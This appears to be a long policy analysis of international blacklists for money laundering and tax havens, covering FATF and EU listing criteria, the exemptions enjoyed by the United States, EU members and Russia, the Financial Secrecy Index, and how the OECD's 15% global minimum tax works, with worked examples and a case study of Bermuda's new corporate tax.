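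The new criteria have not had time to show results, because they apply only to the round of evaluations that began in late 2025. FATF grey-listed Laos and Nepal in February 2025, four months after announcing the criteria. The four countries it added in 2026 had all received their evaluations in 2024, under the old rules. Six of the 18 countries on the list in October 2026 were least developed countries: Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen. FATF normally cannot list a country whose evaluation it adopted in June 2026 until mid-2027, so any fall in the number of poor countries on the list should become visible only after that.

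Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said that FATF should also hold international financial centres to higher standards, since they still help move illicit money around the world (RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, 2024). The new criteria still cover rich havens such as Monaco, however small, if they have more than two banks. They are less suited to poor havens. A country that sells company registrations to foreigners could have far less than $10 billion in broad money, because the companies keep their accounts elsewhere, even if billions pass through those companies.

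## The United States, EU members and other powers that the lists leave out

FATF's new criteria exempt countries whose financial sectors are too small to attract much dirty money. Some very large financial centres stay off the lists for other reasons. The European Union does not assess its own members. The United States has failed too few of FATF's tests to be listed, and the EU has judged it more leniently than Guam, an American territory. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has never agreed to blacklist it.

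### How the EU tax list works

EU finance ministers published their first list of "non-cooperative" tax jurisdictions in December 2017. By then the OECD's list had only one name left, Trinidad and Tobago, and the OECD soon stopped publishing it. The EU listed 17 jurisdictions and put another 47 on a grey list of places that had promised reforms. International Tax Review's *EU plays it safe with tax blacklist* pointed out that known havens were missing.

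The ministers decide together in the Council of the European Union. The Code of Conduct Group, a committee of tax officials from the member states, prepares their decision by screening jurisdictions outside the EU and negotiating with their governments. The EU's executive has a smaller part, and the European Commission (2025) describes the list as an intergovernmental process to which it gives technical help. The criteria fall into three groups:

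- **Transparency.** A jurisdiction must exchange account data automatically, answer foreign tax authorities' requests and join an OECD convention on helping other countries with tax matters. For requests, it needs a grade of at least "largely compliant" from the Global Forum, a body of tax officials that reviews its members.
- **Fair taxation.** It must have no harmful preferential tax schemes. If it charges little or no tax, it must not attract profits without real business activity.
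- **Rules against profit shifting.** It must apply the OECD's minimum standards, which include country-by-country reports. In these, large multinationals tell tax authorities how much profit they made and how much tax they paid in each country.

The demand for real activity brings back the test that the OECD dropped in 2001. Zero-tax places such as Bermuda and the Cayman Islands now meet it by requiring certain companies to have local staff and premises. Laffitte and Montagner note that nobody has published a formal evaluation of how well these rules work.

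EU members choose their own sanctions. They can refuse tax deductions for payments to a listed jurisdiction, charge a withholding tax, tax a subsidiary's profits at home, or tax the dividends it sends back. Listed jurisdictions also lose access to an EU development fund, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes updated* (2026).

On 9 October 2026 the ministers moved Panama and Vietnam to the grey list, leaving eight jurisdictions on the blacklist. The table gives the main reasons for listing these eight, taken from the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the revised EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions* (2026), which ministers approved in February.

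| Jurisdiction | Main reason |
|---|---|
| American Samoa | No automatic exchange of account data |
| Anguilla | Weak enforcement of the rules on real activity |
| Guam | No automatic exchange of account data |
| Palau | Has not signed and ratified the OECD convention |
| Russia | Harmful tax scheme for international holding companies |
| Turks and Caicos Islands | Weak enforcement of the rules on real activity |
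| US Virgin Islands | No automatic exchange, and three harmful tax schemes |
| Vanuatu | Helps companies book profits without real activity |

Apart from Russia, these are all small island jurisdictions, with well under a million people between them.

Panama had been on the EU's tax blacklist since February 2020. It left after reforming a rule that exempted some foreign income from tax, and the Global Forum agreed to review it again (*The Brussels Times' EU tax blacklist shrinks as Panama and Vietnam exit after reforms (2026)*). Cota (2026), in *Panama removed from EU’s tax haven ‘blacklist’*, quotes an economist at a campaign group who credits Panama with acting on recommendations made after the Panama Papers. The 2016 leak showed that a single Panamanian law firm had registered 214,000 shell companies.

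### Guam, Turkey and the United States

Guam is on the blacklist because it does not exchange account data automatically. The United States does not take part in the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) either, and sends other countries only limited data under its own law, FATCA. Palau is on the list because it has not signed and ratified the OECD convention as amended in 2010. The United States has not ratified the amendment either. Simmons & Simmons report that the EU nevertheless concluded the United States could be regarded as meeting its conditions on exchanging information.

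There is some reason to treat Guam and the mainland differently, since the United States sends data to many EU members. But the EU accepted partial data exchange from the United States, a country it could not easily punish.

Turkey has received a different kind of leniency. It refuses to exchange account data with one EU member, evidently Cyprus, which it does not recognise. The Council says its criterion requires exchange with all 27 members, and by February 2026 it had called on Turkey to comply eleven times in five years. Turkey was still on the grey list in October 2026, while Vietnam had gone onto the blacklist and come off it within eight months.

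### Havens inside the EU

The Tax Justice Network's *EU tax haven blacklist report* (2017) applied the criteria that the EU sets for outsiders to its member states as well, and found that Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, then still a member, would fail. This involved some guesswork, because one criterion depends on information that only the Code of Conduct Group has.

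Laffitte and Montagner, writing for the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, had better data. They first tightened the EU's criteria, for example by asking for better automatic exchange and by counting residence and citizenship schemes that help people mislead banks. Under these criteria, Croatia, Estonia, Malta and Romania fell short on automatic exchange, and Malta and Cyprus had high-risk schemes.

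They also tested how much tax multinationals actually pay, which the EU does not. They took country-by-country reports for 2020 to 2022 and divided the tax that profitable companies paid in each country by their profits there. They left out countries with below-median income per person to avoid confusing harmful policy with a weak tax office. The rate was below 7.5% in 27 countries, including Luxembourg, at about 6%, and the Netherlands. Another 27 countries had rates between 7.5% and 15%. Of these 54 countries, only Guam and Panama were on the EU's blacklist at the time.

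Special arrangements can go unnoticed in averages like these, because one company may pay almost nothing while another pays the full rate. This makes the test lenient, as the paper points out. A company's tax can also be low for ordinary reasons, such as past losses set against its profits.

Foreign companies report very high profits in Ireland relative to the wages they pay there, which suggests that the country's low taxes have attracted much more profit than its workforce generates. Malta's official rate is 35%, but foreign shareholders can often reclaim six sevenths of the tax after the company pays a dividend. On €100 of profit, the company pays €35, the shareholders get €30 back, and Malta keeps €5. Cyprus sold citizenship to investors until 2020, and an official inquiry later found that the government had granted more than half of the 6,779 passports unlawfully.

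The Code of Conduct Group has reviewed EU members' preferential tax schemes since 1998. Laffitte and Montagner count 98 that it had judged harmful by 2024. Five members traditionally classed as havens had 39 of them, an average of almost eight each. The other 59 belonged to 20 members not usually considered havens.

Leaving out the large havens also makes the sanctions less useful. Laffitte and Montagner found that only 15% of French firms with the relevant ownership links had any in places on France's blacklist, while about 60% had links to a broader set of havens. Matthew Collin compared jurisdictions on the EU list with similar ones that narrowly avoided it, and found that listing made a jurisdiction more likely to adopt international standards but had no significant effect on offshore wealth or profit shifting.

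Sanctions can work when a list covers the havens that companies use. In 2015 Ecuador put an extra tax on companies whose ultimate owners were in a blacklisted place. Almost all of these companies switched to owners elsewhere, and their declared profits and tax rose.

### The EU's money-laundering list

The EU also lists "high-risk third countries" for money laundering, and banks in the EU must make extra checks on business with them. The Commission draws up this list, and the Council and the European Parliament can reject it. Third countries are countries outside the EU, so no member can appear on the list.

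In February 2019 the Commission tried to go beyond FATF's lists by naming 23 jurisdictions, including Saudi Arabia, Panama and four American territories. The US Treasury rejected the list and said it did not expect American banks to take it into account. Saudi Arabia lobbied against it. In March all 28 member governments voted it down, objecting to how the Commission had prepared it. Since then the Commission has mostly followed FATF.

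FATF is more even-handed about EU members than the EU is. It put Malta on its grey list in 2021, and Croatia and Bulgaria in 2023. Britain, which had left the EU, treated Malta as high-risk, but the EU could not put Malta on its own list.

### American accounts and American companies

Other countries get little account data from the United States because only some have a reciprocal agreement, and even under those agreements American banks do not have to report the beneficial owners of accounts held by companies (Godar and Vergara 2026, *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*).

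If a Mexican investor has a savings account in Miami in their own name, the United States can tell Mexico about the interest. If a Delaware company owns the account instead, Mexico will probably learn nothing about the investor. Under the CRS, a bank in Singapore would have to identify the people who control a company that only held investments.

Latin America is the most exposed to this gap, because its residents keep about 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States. In principle, the CRS and FATCA together cover 76% of the region's offshore wealth. Godar and Vergara calculate that the CRS covers only 44% if the wealth held in the United States stays hidden. Europe and Central Asia are less exposed, with 13% of their offshore wealth in the United States.

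A register of company owners could have given American investigators some of this information. Congress created one in the Corporate Transparency Act, which it passed over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. From January 2024, tens of millions of companies had to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them.

In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting their beneficial owners. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the data that Americans had already filed. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), a company formed under foreign law must still report if it registers to do business in an American state and no exemption applies, but it has to name only its foreign owners.

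A foreign official who wants to hide money can easily avoid this rule by setting up a new company in Delaware instead of registering a Panamanian one there, which would have to report its owner. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would free millions of law-abiding business owners from a burden "without compromising our national security" (Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026)). The burden was real, since most of the exempted companies are ordinary small businesses, but the Treasury could have spared them and still required reports from domestic companies with foreign owners.

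FATF published its latest evaluation of the United States in early December 2026, after a visit in March. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports that the evaluators found weaknesses in company transparency and in the regulation of professionals outside finance. According to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026), they graded ownership transparency "low" and placed the country in enhanced follow-up, which requires it to report back to the other members more often.

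FATF had reached the same verdict on company ownership in 2016, but the United States escaped the grey list because FATF counts failures across the whole system. The country had failing grades on ten of the forty recommendations, and twenty would have triggered a review. It also had "low" or "moderate" grades on three of the eleven results, when nine were needed, and it scored very well on terrorist financing. This method suits a country with many moderate weaknesses, but it does not allow for a single weakness that could matter enormously because so many foreigners use that country's companies.

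### The Financial Secrecy Index

The Financial Secrecy Index, a ranking published by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, does take size into account. It gives each jurisdiction a secrecy score from 0 to 100, based on 20 indicators such as ownership registers and cooperation with foreign tax authorities, and combines that score with the jurisdiction's share of the world's offshore financial services. The United States has ranked first since 2022, including in the 2026 update.

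The formula multiplies the cube of a country's secrecy score by the cube root of its market share. Doubling the score therefore multiplies the result by eight, while doubling the share multiplies it by only about 1.26. In 2025, the United States scored 68.6 and had 25% of the market, while the United Kingdom scored 45 and had about 16%, according to Bou Mansour's *Financial secrecy rocks democracies, Financial Secrecy Index finds*. The American result is about four times the British one, mostly because of the difference in secrecy scores.

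| Jurisdiction | Rank in 2025 | Secrecy score | Share of offshore services |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 68.6 | 25% |
| Cayman Islands | 19 | 73 | far smaller |
| United Kingdom | 20 | 45 | about 16% |

Among the EU members, Luxembourg ranked 5th, Germany 6th, the Netherlands 7th and Ireland 14th. The EU as a whole supplied 21% of the world's financial secrecy by this measure.

Newspapers often misread the ranking. BVI News' *BVI ranked in top 20 countries enabling financial secrecy* (2025) called the United States the most financially secretive jurisdiction in the world, although the same article gives the British Virgin Islands a score of 72. According to the Tax Justice Network's *Indexes & tools*, a higher rank means that a country plays a bigger part in hiding money, not necessarily that it is more secretive.

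Another fair criticism is that a campaign group chose the indicators and the formula. With more weight on size, the United Kingdom would rank much higher than 20th, because only the United States has a larger share. If size did not count, the Cayman Islands would overtake the United States. But the American lead is hard to remove by adjusting the weights, since no other country has so large a share and few of the other big centres score as badly. The index does not measure how much dirty money any country holds, because the share includes honest business too.

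### Global Shell Games

An experiment gives more direct evidence of how easily criminals can buy anonymous companies. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and keep their ownership confidential. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries and published the results in 2012 as *Global Shell Games*.

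FATF's standards require such firms to find out who their customers are. The researchers recorded whether each firm asked for certified proof of identity, asked for weaker proof, asked for none, or did not reply. They also varied the emails at random. In the basic version, the customer was a consultant in a rich country with little corruption. In others, the customer worked on government contracts in a very corrupt country, or for a charity in a region associated with terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules or offered extra money to get round them.

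Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. The researchers calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 25 firms in tax havens before one offered an untraceable company, compared with about 8 in rich countries. Among firms that specialise in setting up companies, only Kenya's were more willing than those in the United States to sell an untraceable one.

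Mentioning the rules did not make firms more careful, even when the email also mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra made them much less likely to ask for certified documents. Many firms failed to react to obvious signs of corruption or terrorism.

These results suggest that the campaigns changed the havens' practices as well as their laws. Havens had spent a decade under threat of listing, and many now licensed and inspected the firms that set up companies, while most American states did neither. But the experiment can't prove that the lists caused the difference, because established havens also have professional firms with a reputation to protect.

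The researchers studied only emails and did not complete the purchases, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The emails are also about fifteen years old. Britain has since opened a public register of company owners, while the United States created a register and then exempted domestic companies from it.

### Why Russia is not on the blacklist

FATF suspended Russia on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. This was the first time it had suspended a member. Russia lost its seat at meetings but still has to follow FATF's standards, and it remains in the regional group for Eurasia. Ukraine has asked FATF several times to blacklist Russia. According to Newsroom America, FATF left the blacklist unchanged in October 2026.

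FATF's procedure is one explanation for Russia's absence from the lists. Russia's last evaluation, in 2019, was good enough to avoid every trigger for a review, and the triggers do not include invading another country. Ukraine argues that Russia now helps sanctioned states such as North Korea and builds networks to evade sanctions, so its conduct threatens the financial system regardless of its laws.

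FATF could act on that argument, since a member can nominate a country for review. But its members decide by consensus, and they include China, India, Brazil and South Africa, which have kept trading with Russia. According to press reports, China and India were among the opponents of listing Russia. FATF does not publish these discussions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the objections were about procedure or trade.

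Western sanctions already cut major Russian banks off from much of the dollar and euro system. A FATF blacklisting would therefore matter most to banks in countries that have not joined the sanctions, and FATF would need their governments' consent. The EU did not need their consent for its own lists. EU ministers added Russia to the EU's tax list in February 2023, and in December 2025 the Commission decided to add it to the EU's money-laundering list too.

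### Are the exemptions justified?

EU governments can argue that they don't need a blacklist for members, which are under more legal control than any haven outside the EU. Members must obey EU directives on tax and money laundering, and the Commission can take them to court. Ireland had to recover back tax from Apple against its wishes. In April 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Malta's sale of citizenship to investors broke EU law. The Code of Conduct Group also keeps looking for harmful schemes, and it found four between late 2022 and June 2023 (Agence Europe's *EU Member States are applying more defensive measures against third countries*).

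But a court can enforce only the rules that exist, and before the minimum tax no EU rule set a floor under members' corporate tax. Some of the rules also protect other members but do little for countries outside the EU, such as Kenya. Bou Mansour names 13 EU countries, including Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg and Malta, that reserve the right not to help countries outside the EU collect unpaid tax, though EU law obliges them to help each other. In public country-by-country reports, companies must give separate figures for EU members and listed jurisdictions but can combine those for most other countries.

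If members already had to meet the standard under EU law, assessing them publicly would do them little harm and would answer the charge of hypocrisy. The results from the Tax Justice Network and the EU Tax Observatory suggest why ministers have not agreed to it.

The American defence is that a large economy has other safeguards, which is partly true. The United States has powerful prosecutors and has fined banks heavily, and since 2018 its banks have had to ask many company customers who owns them. But in 2021 Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, said there was a good argument that "the best place to hide and launder ill-gotten gains" was the United States (Common Dreams (2022)). The safeguards also mainly serve American investigators. Foreign tax offices can get the information only on request, an arrangement the G20 judged inadequate when havens offered it.

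Listing the United States would also be impractical, because much of world trade would slow down if FATF told banks to make extra checks on every American payment. American banks and the dollar make the lists frightening to other countries, so the United States would be the hardest country to list even if every other member wanted to. Its absence from the lists is therefore not evidence that its companies and accounts do less harm.

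The exemptions also leave places where people can move offshore wealth. Godar and Vergara report that this wealth stayed at about 7% of the world's household financial wealth from 2001 to 2023, while it shifted from Switzerland towards Asia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, the last haven outside an agreement gains the most. The United States is by far the largest financial centre outside the CRS. But secrecy cannot be the only attraction, because the United Kingdom applies the CRS and its share has grown too.

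## How the global minimum tax works

A French company can pay its own subsidiary in a haven €100 million a year for the use of a brand, and both can record the payment openly in their accounts. The payment lowers the company's taxable profit in France, and the subsidiary is taxed on the same sum at a low rate. Automatic reporting of bank accounts doesn't help the French tax office, which already knows who owns the subsidiary. Blacklists haven't helped much either, because they leave out most of the large havens. The OECD wanted to stop arrangements like this in 1998, but gave up its demand for real business activity in 2001.

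### From the base erosion project to a 15% floor

The OECD returned to the problem in 2013, when tax avoidance by multinationals had become a political issue. That September, it and the G20 adopted 15 actions against "base erosion and profit shifting", the practice of moving taxable profit out of the countries where a company does business. According to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021), the finished package reached G20 leaders in November 2015. It strengthened the requirements for real activity and made large groups disclose more, partly through the country-by-country reports that Laffitte and Montagner later used.

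The package set no minimum rate. A company could still move a few staff to a low-tax country and book a large profit there, and governments still had a reason to undercut one another. Devereux (2022), in *International Tax Competition and Coordination with a Global Minimum Tax*, explains that even if about 140 countries all charged the same rate, companies could go on shifting profit to any haven that stayed out. A minimum tax therefore has to cover a company's profit wherever the company declares it.

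In October 2021, 136 of the 140 countries and territories then in the project agreed on a minimum rate of 15%. Chen and Sun (2024), in *The Global Minimum Tax, Investment Incentives and Asymmetric Tax Competition*, write that the Biden administration had first proposed 21%, and that the rate was lowered to win over low-tax countries. The accounting firm EY noted that the July version of the deal had provided for "at least 15%". Ireland did not join in July but did after the words "at least" were removed.

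The global minimum tax is also known as Pillar Two because it was the second part of a larger deal. KPMG (2021) explained that members need not adopt the rules but must accept that other members will apply them. A haven that signed therefore accepted that other countries could tax profits it chose not to tax.

### Which companies, and how much

The tax covers groups with annual revenue of €750 million or more in at least two of the previous four years. The OECD (2025) estimates that these groups account for over 90% of the world's corporate tax base. A group can ignore a country where it has less than €10 million of revenue and less than €1 million of profit. Income from international shipping is also exempt if the company manages its ships from the country where it books the income.

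A group calculates its effective tax rate in each country by dividing the income taxes its companies paid there by their combined profits in that country. The profits come from the accounts the group prepares for its shareholders, with some adjustments, so a haven cannot help a company by defining taxable profit narrowly.

The group has to do this separately for each country. Suppose it earns €100 million in France and pays 30%, and earns another €100 million in a haven and pays 2%. Its average rate is 16%, which is above the floor, but it still owes extra tax on the haven profit.

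Before calculating that extra tax, the group deducts a percentage of its payroll and of its tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, in the low-tax country. The OECD's *Minimum Tax Implementation Handbook (Pillar Two)* (2023) explains that the deduction exempts a fixed return on real activity from the tax. The tax then falls mainly on profits from things like patents and brands, which a company can move easily.

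Take a subsidiary that earns €100 million in a haven and pays €2 million in tax. It has a payroll of €10 million and tangible assets of €20 million.

1. Its effective tax rate is €2 million divided by €100 million, or 2%.
2. The floor is 15%, so the top-up rate is 13%.
3. In 2026 the deduction is 9.4% of payroll (€0.94 million) plus 7.4% of assets (€1.48 million), or €2.42 million in all.
4. The top-up tax is 13% of the remaining €97.58 million, which is €12.69 million.

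The group now owes €14.69 million on this profit instead of €2 million. The deduction shrinks every year until it reaches 5% of both payroll and assets in 2033, when the same subsidiary would owe a top-up tax of about €12.8 million.

The deduction matters much more to a subsidiary that makes something. With a payroll of €200 million and assets of €400 million, the top-up tax on the same profit would be only €6.7 million. If the subsidiary owned a factory worth €1.4 billion, the deduction would be larger than its profit. The haven could keep taxing it at 2%, and no other country would collect a top-up tax.

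### Who collects the money

The low-tax country has the first right to the €12.69 million. If it charges a domestic top-up tax, which uses the same calculation, the other countries collect nothing.

If the low-tax country does not charge the top-up tax, the OECD's income inclusion rule gives the right to charge it to the country of the group's parent company. If that country hasn't adopted the rule, the right passes down the chain of holding companies to the first country that has.

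The last resort is the undertaxed profits rule, or backstop, which divides the tax among the other countries where the group operates. Each country disallows enough of the local subsidiary's tax deductions to raise its share. Half of the tax is divided according to the number of the group's employees in each country, and half according to the value of its tangible assets there.

Suppose that only Germany and Japan have adopted the backstop, and that the group has 6,000 employees and €300 million of assets in Germany, and 4,000 employees and €700 million of assets in Japan. Germany has 60% of the employees and 30% of the assets, so it collects 45% of the tax, or €5.71 million, and Japan collects €6.98 million. Employees in countries without the backstop don't count, so the two countries can claim the whole €12.69 million even if most of the group's staff work elsewhere.

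The backstop also covers low-taxed profit in the parent company's own country, so a group cannot avoid the tax simply by moving its headquarters to a haven.

| Who has adopted the rules | Who collects the €12.69m | Haven's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The haven | The haven | €14.69m |
| The parent's country, but not the haven | The parent's country | €2m |
| Only other countries where the group operates | Those countries, by staff and assets | €2m |
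| Nobody | Nobody | €2m |

The haven can collect the top-up tax first because the model rules of December 2021, published two months after the agreement, added a domestic top-up tax. Devereux regards this as a major concession to low-tax countries, and thinks it unclear what governments had believed they were agreeing to in October. The Oxford policy brief *Pillar 2* points out that the change in effect altered the order of collection, and therefore which countries would gain.

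### The haven's choice

The haven in the example can charge the top-up tax or refuse. What it gains depends on whether other countries apply the rules.

| | Others apply the rules | Others do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Haven charges the top-up tax** | Haven collects €14.7m; company pays €14.7m | Haven collects €14.7m if the company stays, but the company can pay €2m in another haven |
| **Haven refuses** | Haven collects €2m; company pays €14.7m | Haven collects €2m; company pays €2m |

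The right-hand column shows the situation before the minimum tax, when a haven that raised its rate alone would probably have lost the company and the €2 million with it. In the left-hand column, refusing costs the haven €12.7 million a year and attracts no companies, because the company pays the same either way. In its handbook, the OECD tells governments that a domestic top-up tax generally changes only which country receives the money.

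The last haven to hold out therefore gains nothing, unlike in Elsayyad and Konrad's model of bank secrecy. A large company that moves its profit to the last haven without a top-up tax still pays 15%, but that haven does not collect the top-up. Havens also have no reason to insist on an Isle of Man clause that lets them wait for every competitor to act, since they lose revenue while they wait.

However, the haven may not keep all of the company's profit. If the profit would otherwise face a 25% tax in France, booking it in the haven used to save the group €23 million and now saves €10.3 million. Some groups will decide that the smaller saving doesn't justify the legal fees. The haven would still collect more than before if about €15 million of the €100 million stayed. A country that already charged 12.5% has much less to gain and would lose revenue if more than about a sixth of the profit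 left.

Chen and Sun also find that the effect on a small country is uncertain. In their model, if tax rates stay as they are, the small country loses revenue when companies can shift profit cheaply and gains when they cannot. If governments then adjust their rates, a 15% floor raises revenue in both the small country and the large one. The small country can still be worse off if its government cares a lot about companies' after-tax profits.

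### What a haven can still offer

Under the global minimum tax, a haven can still charge smaller groups nothing. Countries can also compete for real investment, and they can do this better with a low ordinary rate and a separate top-up tax than with a flat 15% rate.

The OECD's handbook gives the example of a company with a profit of 100, an effective rate of 10% and a deduction of 25. A domestic top-up tax charges 5% on the remaining 75, or 3.75, while an ordinary minimum tax would have to charge 5% on the whole 100, or 5. Chen and Sun argue that this difference can lead a country to keep its own rate below the floor, even at zero, and collect the top-up.

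Subsidies are a larger gap. Suppose the haven raises its ordinary tax to 15%, collects €15 million, and then gives the company €10 million back. If it does this by cutting the tax bill, the effective rate falls to 5% and the top-up tax takes back €9.76 million. If it instead grants a tax credit that it must refund in full within four years, the rules treat the €10 million as extra income. The effective rate is then 15 divided by 110, or 13.6%, and the top-up tax is only about €1.5 million.

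After the subsidy, the company would pay about €6.5 million, less than half of what it would owe in a haven that offered none. The haven would keep that €6.5 million, more than three times what it collected at 2%. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank critical of the minimum tax, expects competition to shift from low rates to such subsidies, and points out that not every country can afford them. A haven could pay for them with revenue from the minimum tax.

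### How many countries have to take part

The payoff table depends on other countries collecting the tax. The OECD says a "critical mass" of them is enough, and Devereux thinks the number may be quite small. Most large multinationals have their headquarters in a few rich countries, so agreement among the G7 would probably have been enough. Once those countries apply the rules, a haven has a clear reason to adopt them too. Headquarters countries also have a reason to apply the rules, because if they do not tax their groups' haven profits, other countries can do so through the backstop.

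The backstop is limited, though, because it can only refuse deductions that a company actually has. Suppose a group owes €12.5 million a year in top-up tax. Its only business in the countries that have adopted the backstop is a sales office with €10 million of annual costs, in a country with a 25% tax rate. Refusing every deduction raises €2.5 million. The country can carry the remaining €10 million of tax forward, but another €12.5 million will be due the next year. A company that sells to customers in a country without having a subsidiary or branch there escapes that country's backstop.

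In *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax*, Cui (2024) disputes the claim that once a critical mass of countries adopts the tax, the rest will follow. Cui assumes that governments want to maximise national income, and argues that countries with many multinationals will lose heavily and that most would do better to withdraw. If the subsidiary in the example belongs to a French group and the haven collects the top-up tax, the group's owners lose €12.69 million and the French treasury receives none of it.

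France can recover some tax if the group decides to book more profit at home. By Cui's measure this is not a gain, because the money only passes from a French company to the French state. But finance ministers may well count it as one, because they have campaigned against havens since the 1990s largely to protect tax revenue. Devereux notes that large multinationals have shareholders around the world, so France would bear only part of the owners' loss.

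The number of adopting countries has grown since Cui wrote. At the start of 2024, 25 countries had final laws in force. By January 2026, more than 65 jurisdictions had adopted the rules or committed to them, according to *Agreement on Side-by-Side Package for Global Minimum Tax*, by van Brederode, Kreukniet and colleagues. This growth is weaker evidence against Cui's prediction than it seems, because an EU directive obliged all 27 members to legislate and the prediction concerns the long run. The United States has also obtained an exemption for its own groups, which since 2026 have owed only domestic top-up taxes under the rules, as Valério and Choi (2026) explain in *The Two Sides of the Story*.

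The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Will Pillar 2 halt tax competition?* compares the agreement to a cartel whose members promise not to undercut an agreed price. A cartel lasts only while its members would lose more than they would gain by breaking that promise.

### Why this is not a blacklist

A blacklist can hurt people in the haven who have nothing to do with company tax, for example by disrupting a shopkeeper's payments to a foreign supplier. The minimum tax falls on the multinational and does not affect those payments.

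The global minimum tax also doesn't require anyone to decide which countries are havens. The calculation is the same for a group's profits in Bermuda, Ireland or Germany, so the EU cannot exempt its own members as it does with its tax blacklist. A low effective rate is enough to trigger the tax, even if the country has signed every treaty and answers every request for information.

The minimum tax also rewards the countries that enforce it. The sanctions that the OECD threatened in 2000 required each member to act against its own companies, and a member could spare them the cost by not acting. Now, if a parent company's country does not collect the minimum tax, its companies may owe the same tax to other countries. This incentive exists only because there is money to collect, and a rule against dangerous AI development would not necessarily raise any.

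### The revenue forecasts

The OECD (2021) forecast that the minimum tax would raise around $150 billion a year in new revenue. A *Financial Times* headline at the end of 2023 put the figure at up to $220 billion. In 2024 Felix Hugger and other OECD economists expected an average of $155 billion to $192 billion a year. In 2023 the International Monetary Fund expected that, with less tax competition, governments would also raise their average tax rate from 22.2% to 24.3%, which could increase revenue by 8.1%.

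All these forecasts predate the exemption for American groups, so they are probably too high. They also depend on how much profit companies move back and how many governments return the money as subsidies.

Chen and Sun report that Oxfam and the EU Tax Observatory wanted a higher floor, of 21% or even 25%. The Oxford legal scholar Vella objects more fundamentally that governments should not prop up a system that taxes profit where it arises. Such a tax always gives countries a reason to undercut one another. Devereux contrasts it with value added tax, which a business pays where its customers are. Customers rarely move to lower a supplier's tax bill, so governments have little reason to compete over the rate.

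The share that goes to rich countries is even less certain than the total. In 2022 Mona Baraké and colleagues estimated that G7 countries would collect about €90 billion if the top-up tax went to the parent companies' countries, but only €17 billion if it went to the countries where the profits arise. Each haven that introduces a domestic top-up tax moves the G7's receipts towards the lower figure.

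## The minimum tax in force and the exemption of US companies, 2024 to 2026

Most of the well-known havens decided to collect the top-up tax themselves. The minimum tax took effect in Britain and most of the European Union around the start of 2024. Ireland, Barbados and the Bahamas began charging large groups 15% at the same time, and seven more havens followed in 2025.

| Haven | Ordinary tax on company profits | 15% tax on large groups |
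|---|---|---|
| Bahamas | None | From 2024 |
| Barbados | 9% | From 2024 |
| Bermuda | None | From 2025 |
| Guernsey, Isle of Man, Jersey | 0% for most companies | From 2025 |
| Hong Kong | 16.5% | From 2025 |
| Singapore | 17% | From 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | 9% | From 2025 |
| British Virgin Islands, Cayman Islands | None | Not adopted |

Hong Kong and Singapore already had official corporate tax rates above 15%, but tax incentives and exemptions for foreign income often brought a company's actual rate below that.

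The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, which stayed out, do most of their business with customers the tax does not reach. Cayman's largest trade is hosting investment funds, and the rules exempt a fund that is the parent of its own group. Most companies on the British Virgin Islands' register belong to owners whose businesses are far below the €750 million threshold. To adopt the tax, either government would have to build a tax office to collect from relatively few groups.

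### Bermuda

Bermuda has about 64,000 people and several of the world's largest reinsurers, which sell insurance to other insurers. It taxed wages and imports but not company profits, and had assured international companies in writing that it would not tax their profits before 2035. A law of December 2023 overrode those assurances. Since January 2025, groups above the threshold have paid 15% tax on their profits, while smaller companies still pay none.

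Bermuda's first corporate income tax receipts came to $279 million, against a forecast of $187.5 million, according to *Budget Press Conference Remarks* (Government of Bermuda, 2026). For the year from April 2026 the government budgeted $753.2 million, which is nearly $12,000 for each resident and more than a third of all its revenue. In September 2026 the premier, David Burt, told parliament that the tax had brought in more than $1 billion since it began, according to *Burt: More than $1bn in CIT payments made to date* (Solomon, 2026). The government had therefore collected almost the amount budgeted for the whole year in less than six months.

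Burt promised not to spend the revenue from the new tax on the everyday costs of government, and compared it to North Sea oil, which Norway saved and Britain spent. The budget figures in Deloitte's *Bermuda Budget 2026/27 Snapshot* (2026) are narrowly consistent with the promise, since other revenue of about $1.28 billion slightly exceeds day-to-day spending of $1.25 billion. The new tax covers nearly all of the $125 million of interest, the $182 million of capital projects and the $473 million surplus.

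Bermuda is using much of the money to pay down debt. It plans to repay $605 million of bonds by January 2027, which would cut its gross debt by 18% and save $25 million a year in interest. From 2027–28 it will put $100 million a year into a fund to cushion bad years and $200 million a year into one for repaying debt. It will also set up a sovereign wealth fund. Over any three years, at least 70% of net receipts must go to interest, debt reduction or financial assets, according to KPMG (2026).

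Residents have received some of the money through lower payroll taxes. At the rates Deloitte lists, an employee on $96,000 saves $840 a year, and one on $250,000 saves $60. The payroll tax rate for international companies fell from 10.25% to 9.75%, so a firm with a payroll of $20 million saves $100,000. The government also expects to return part of the tax as credits. In November it announced a further payroll tax cut for January 2027, after forecasting a larger surplus (The Royal Gazette's *Payroll taxes to be cut as bigger budget surplus is forecast* (2026)).

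It is less clear how long the money will last. Reinsurers earn a lot in years with few disasters and can lose heavily in a year of bad hurricanes. Burt warned in February that 2025 might be the peak year for receipts. In November the chairman of the island's association of international companies also predicted lower revenues (Fox, 2026, *Expect leaner CIT revenues ahead, Abic chairman warns*).

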